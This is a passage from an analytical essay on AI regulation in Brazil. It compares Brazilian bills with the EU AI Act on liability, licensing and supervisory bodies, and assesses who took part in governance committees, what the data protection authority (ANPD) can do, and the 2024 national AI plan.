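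Some Brazilian lawyers doubt that AI needs special liability rules. Mulholland cites Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argue that new questions do not always require new legal solutions. A São Paulo case offers some support both for and against this view. A professional announcer claimed that an advertisement made with a Microsoft AI tool had used his voice without permission. The first judge dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated, but in October 2024 an appeal court overturned that judgment and ordered experts to compare the voices.

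Mulholland thinks the case confirms that judges are having to fill a gap in the law. But the appeal court found a way to obtain the missing evidence under existing rules. That would be harder for the applicant because she has only a rejection email, whereas the announcer could hear a voice like his own in the advertisement.

If she won, she would still have to show what she had lost. A review cannot easily give her a job that someone else now has, and she may not have been the best candidate even without the bias. Brazilian law also compensates people for harm to their dignity, which would probably be easier to claim than lost wages, but the compensation might not justify the cost of suing on her own. Pacheco's original bill allowed people to enforce their rights collectively, which would suit a case where the software had rejected hundreds of applicants from the same districts.

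### The applicant in the European Union

The EU AI Act also classifies recruitment software as high-risk. If the applicant lived in Europe, the employer would have to tell her that it was using the software to make or assist decisions about her. Article 86 would give her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affected her in a way she considered harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She would have this right even if a recruiter made the final choice.

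The 2021 draft that Belli and colleagues used for comparison had no such right. The EU added it during negotiations, and it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems.

The AI Act itself would not let a job applicant demand a new decision if a recruiter rejected her on an AI system's recommendation. She could complain to a supervisory authority, but for human review she would have to rely on the GDPR, which normally grants it only for solely automated decisions. PL 2338/2023 would give her a stronger right to contest the rejection because its right to review also covers recommendations that a recruiter follows.

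The Act has no rules on compensation either. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in September 2022. Victims would generally still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

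The European applicant could still claim compensation under the GDPR if the employer had broken data protection rules. EU equality law also requires an employer to prove that it did not discriminate once an applicant has established facts that suggest it did. This resembles Brazil's Article 37, but she would first have to establish those facts, and other applicants' scores would again be hard to obtain.

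From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will make manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. The rules cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination, so a patient injured because of faulty triage software could use them but a rejected job applicant could not.

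## Who supervises AI and who is heard

Few people would go to court over a rejected job application, so an AI law depends heavily on the body that enforces it. In its submission to the EBIA consultation, more than a year before the Chamber voted on PL 21/2020, CTS-FGV asked for a "specialised and independent regulatory body, capable of reviewing and licensing algorithmic decision systems" (quoted in Belli and colleagues).

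This regulator would have decided what audits a system needed, what technical and legal requirements it had to meet, and which decisions required a fuller explanation or human review. It would also have considered how hard each kind of system is to understand. Curzi helped write the submission, and Gaspar repeated the proposal in texts he co-signed in 2021 and 2022.

### Licences and self-assessment

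Belli and colleagues say that this approach resembles the draft EU AI Act. The two assess risk in a similar way, because both would look at categories of AI and the danger they pose to people's rights. They are much less alike on licensing, because the EU lets most developers of high-risk systems do their own checks and requires an outside organisation to check only some systems, such as AI in medical devices that already need outside approval.

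Developers can even decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. The Act requires them only to document that assessment and register the system, according to a March 2026 note by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, companies, academics and civil society.

National authorities supervise high-risk systems once they are on the market. A supplier of recruitment software can therefore start selling it in Europe without first getting a regulator's permission, which a licensing system would require. The European AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, helps coordinate these authorities, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

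Licensing could stop a biased system before it rejected anyone, but someone would have to review every application. Belli and colleagues do not say how many systems would have needed a licence or how many reviewers that would take. The European approach needs fewer officials at the start, but it depends on companies being honest and on authorities finding those that are not.

PL 2338/2023 has no general licensing system either. CGI.br's main complaint about supervision is that the Senate made the preliminary risk assessment optional for most systems. Under the bill, companies are supposed to use this assessment to work out which duties apply to them. CGI.br proposes changing "may" to "must" in Article 12, with a simpler procedure for small companies and low-impact systems.

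That is a sensible change. Under the Senate's text, carrying out the assessment can count in a company's favour when the authority decides on penalties. But a company that suspects its product is high-risk may still prefer not to have that in writing.

### A strategy with nobody in charge

The government left the proposed regulator out of the EBIA. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, the short version of their May 2021 report, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça compared the EBIA to a letter of intent. The document, about fifty pages long, named no body responsible for carrying out the strategy as a whole and set no deadlines or indicators of success.

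The two authors criticized the EBIA for lacking features that other Brazilian government plans already had. The national plans for digital transformation and for the internet of things both had governing bodies, and the digital transformation strategy had measurable benchmarks in each of its nine areas.

They also objected that many of its "strategic actions" were really aims. One was to keep specialised technology workers in Brazil, but the document didn't explain how. On policing, the EBIA cited a study of facial recognition by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, but didn't clearly report the study's conclusion that video surveillance had a limited effect on crime. It acknowledged the risk of discrimination but left the safeguards to other, unnamed "regulatory bodies".

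The ministry soon set up a governance committee to manage the strategy. The committee first met in May 2021 and later published an activity report for 2021 and a plan for 2022. It was not the independent regulator that CTS-FGV had wanted, because the ministry ran it and chose whom to invite.

### Who attended the committee

Belli and colleagues counted the people at the committee's first four meetings. At the first, 34 people (42%) came from government and 20 (24.7%) from business associations. Some institutions sent several people, but counting each institution once gives similar shares, 34.8% for government and 26.1% for business associations. The pattern continued at later meetings.

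Belli and colleagues classified participants by the interests they mainly represented instead of by legal form. Brazil's National Confederation of Industries, for example, is legally a non-profit, so a conventional count would group it with human rights organisations. They gave separate categories to business associations and to non-profits that manage public funds, whose interests overlap with the government's.

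This is a better method for seeing who attended, and the data was published so that others could check it. It still involves judgement, because two associations in the same category can want opposite things. The later meetings are also harder to interpret because many more participants gave no affiliation, and they were left as "non-specified" even when it was easy to find out where they worked.

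The ANPD did not appear until the fourth meeting. It was also not in the committee's working group on legislation and ethics, whose members included Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and the campaign group Transparência Brasil. Its absence is striking because it was the only regulator that could already make binding rules on AI that uses personal data.

Attendance doesn't show influence, however, since a single academic might have drafted a recommendation at a meeting attended by twenty lobbyists. The government's large share is unsurprising because the ministry chaired the meetings. Showing that business shaped the results would require comparing what each group asked for with what the committee decided. The meetings were closed, and the researchers received no reply when they asked for access. Their evidence is therefore stronger on secrecy and unequal access than on business control.

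### Did Brazil ignore what it could have learned?

Belli and colleagues cite the attendance count as part of their "anti-Collingridge" criticism that Brazil neither learned much about AI while the technology was young nor proposed rules strong enough to steer it.

Their first evidence is the EBIA consultation, which drew 908 published contributions and 12 more sent directly to the ministry. The final strategy repeated much of the draft and remained very general. Gaspar and Curzi note that it missed, for example, Singapore's practical guidance on AI, which the technology industry association Brasscom had pointed to, and the more detailed declaration on human rights that Data Privacy Brasil had recommended. These examples are convincing, but nobody counted how many suggestions the ministry adopted, and it could not have followed all 920 contributions, since they disagreed with one another.

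The second is the working group on legislation, which had met twice by December 2021 and produced no concrete results, although it could have discussed the AI bills in Congress. Its parent committee first met only about four months before the Chamber passed PL 21/2020, so even an active working group would have had little time to influence deputies. It could still have advised the Senate.

The third, the bill's conflict with the LGPD and consumer law, is good evidence of careless drafting. It has less to do with the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators can know a lot about AI and still overlook an existing law. It also complicates the claim that the bill would have had little effect. If courts had let the bill weaken people's rights under the LGPD, it could have had a considerable effect even if developers had carried on as before.

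The evidence therefore supports the accusation that Brazil wasted chances to learn better than it supports the forecast about the bill's effect.

CTS-FGV started the process that led to the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights, and helped run it with the Justice Ministry and CGI.br. The process included several open consultations. Belli and colleagues, who have a stake in this model, cite it as proof that Brazil can make digital policy with broad participation.

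### The jurists' commission and later hearings

Belli and colleagues were more positive about the jurists' commission, which the Senate had appointed shortly before they finished their article. They praised its efforts to consult a diverse range of speakers, but suggested that these efforts were probably a response to criticism of its membership, which was all lawyers and included no Black people.

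Inviting other people to speak only partly solves that problem, since the members still choose which advice to put in the draft. A computer scientist on the commission might have warned that companies cannot explain some systems the way a lawyer would like. Black members might have brought direct experience of the discrimination the authors feared from facial recognition. Even without such members, the commission's draft covered indirect discrimination and steps against bias. The authors wrote the article before that draft, so their judgment applies only to the process.

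Congress has since held many more hearings. Gomes, the Senate committee's rapporteur, counted 12 by early July 2024 and reported another that September. He called the discussions among the Senate's most open and participatory of recent years, though he had helped to lead the process. In the Chamber, the special committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

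This is a great improvement on 2021, but the number of hearings has the same weakness as the attendance figures. The Senate committee removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list in December 2024, three months after the last hearing that Gomes lists. CGI.br has asked the Chamber to give people enough time to read and respond to the rapporteur's new text before the final vote. This extra time could matter more than another round of hearings, because the public can't comment usefully on changes it hasn't seen.

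### The ANPD's capacity

Because PL 21/2020 left AI to existing regulators, Belli and colleagues assumed that the ANPD would have to write and enforce the rules on AI and personal data by itself, and they doubted it could.

The government had set up the ANPD only in November 2020. It had recently grown from 36 staff to 72, most of them on loan from other public bodies and new to data protection. Only two or three had a technical background, according to an unofficial estimate the authors obtained in conversation with ANPD staff in July 2022. The authority had a small budget and a long list of overdue rules to write under the LGPD. Until June 2022, it had answered directly to the president's office.

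The staff numbers are more than four years old and don't reliably show what the ANPD can do today. The ANPD gained autonomy in 2022 and is now a regulatory agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados. Its work has also grown, because a September 2025 law on protecting children online gave it more duties. A better test is whether its staff and budget keep pace with its responsibilities.

The ANPD has nevertheless wanted to lead AI supervision. Its submission to the Senate, *PL 2338* (2024), argued that it was well placed to do so because data protection already covers both the public and private sectors. Like any regulator, the ANPD has an interest in gaining powers, but its argument has some force because it already deals with banks, hospitals, employers and public bodies. However, it has no special expertise in AI that may use no personal data, such as software that predicts when a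 factory machine will break down.

### The SIA

The Senate's text of PL 2338/2023 divides the work through the SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance. The ANPD would coordinate it together with other executive bodies, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported after the vote. (The same article names three senators who declared their opposition, so the Senate's approval was not unanimous, as TozziniFreire had described it.)

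Existing agencies would remain the main regulators in their own sectors, so the Central Bank, for instance, would regulate AI in banking. The ANPD would be the "residual" regulator, with full powers over activities that have no regulator of their own. These could well include recruitment at a logistics company, which PL 21/2020 had left without a clear regulator.

Some senators wanted to remove the residual role, arguing that it concentrated too much power in one authority. Gomes kept it but clarified in the text that it filled a gap and did not duplicate other agencies' powers. Keeping it seems right, because without a residual regulator, nobody would supervise some high-risk systems.

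He also rejected a proposal to give business confederations three seats in the SIA, arguing that the SIA was meant to coordinate public bodies. That would keep companies from sitting among their own regulators, but it also means the SIA lacks the mixed membership that Belli and colleagues admire in CGI.br.

### The president's bill

The SIA has a constitutional problem because PL 2338/2023 came from a senator, and in Brazil only the president can propose a law that creates federal executive bodies or gives them new duties. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, someone could ask the Supreme Court to strike down the SIA. CGI.br (2026) explains in a January note that the government introduced PL 6237/2025 in December 2025 to avoid this defect.

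*Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a request for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers to review the bill, reproduces the bill's full text. The bill keeps sector regulators and the ANPD's residual role, but puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) above them. The heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD would sit on the council. It would set national AI policy and approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and sector regulators would carry out. It could also require them to consider changes to the list of high-risk uses.

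The ANPD would still write binding general rules on impact assessments, what companies must disclose about their AI systems and how they report serious incidents. Within their own areas, the ANPD and sector regulators could order audits, reclassify a system, add high-risk uses and punish violations. Sector regulators could also require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for a high-risk system before it goes on sale. This is the closest the bill comes to the licensing CTS-FGV proposed, though it would license the professional more than the system.

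The council is a reasonable idea because AI affects jobs, industry and education, and elected governments should set priorities across them. But ministers could outnumber the ANPD five to one. Detailed guidelines from them could weaken the independence that CTS-FGV asked for and that Belli and colleagues found lacking in the ANPD's early years. Under the Senate's bill, the ANPD would be the leading authority, with no council of ministers above it.

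The president's bill would also create two advisory committees. One would represent civil society, industry and people affected by AI, and the other would consist of scientists and experts independent of the regulated companies. Neither could block a decision, and the executive would set their membership by decree. That could repeat the problem with the EBIA committee, whose bylaws referred only to "invited institutions". CGI.br welcomes the committees and has asked for a seat on the first.

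The bill has some safeguards. Before adding a use to the high-risk list, regulators would have to analyse the likely impact and let affected people and industries comment. When writing general rules, the ANPD would have to consult the SIA's members, including the advisory committees, and publish its analysis of their contributions. If the same rule had applied to the EBIA, readers could have seen why the ministry ignored so many suggestions.

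This will work only if Congress also passes the president's bill, alone or merged with PL 2338/2023. The drafting suggests a merger, since several articles refer to duties "in this law", such as impact assessments, that only PL 2338/2023 would impose. Belli and colleagues had urged legislators to specify who would implement AI rules and with what resources. The president's bill gives the ANPD a long list of tasks but has no article on its staff or budget.

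### Regulation in the 2024 AI plan

Brazil's science ministry published the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) in July 2024. *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar, 2024), the most recent of Gaspar's longer pieces, assesses how far the plan would help Brazil develop and control AI in its own interests. It uses criteria from Belli, who lists eight things a country needs for this, including data, computing power, education and an appropriate regulatory framework.

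They briefly describe PL 2338/2023 as setting obligations for AI providers and operators, including impact assessments throughout a system's life, and providing for a supervisory authority to apply the law and update the EBIA. They do not say whether they support the bill. The article went to press before the Senate vote, so it does not cover the final Senate text or the president's bill.

The three authors matched each of the plan's 54 structural actions, its longer-term projects, to the need that it most directly served. Algorithms received about 46% of the money, data and computing power about 20% each, education 11%, electricity 2% and cybersecurity 1%. No action had regulation as a core element, and none had internet connectivity either. (The amounts they give for each category add up to about 24.4 billion reais, although they put the total at 22.5 billion. This doesn't affect the finding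 on regulation.)

The result partly reflects the method, since an action that supported both data management and regulation could count only once. Writing rules also costs far less than the 1.8 billion reais that the plan sets aside for upgrading a supercomputer. CGI.br notes that the plan does have a section on supporting AI regulation and governance, which includes an observatory that monitors AI in Brazil. But a regulator needs inspectors, engineers and lawyers, and a plan with no structural action mainly about regulation is unlikely to pay for them.
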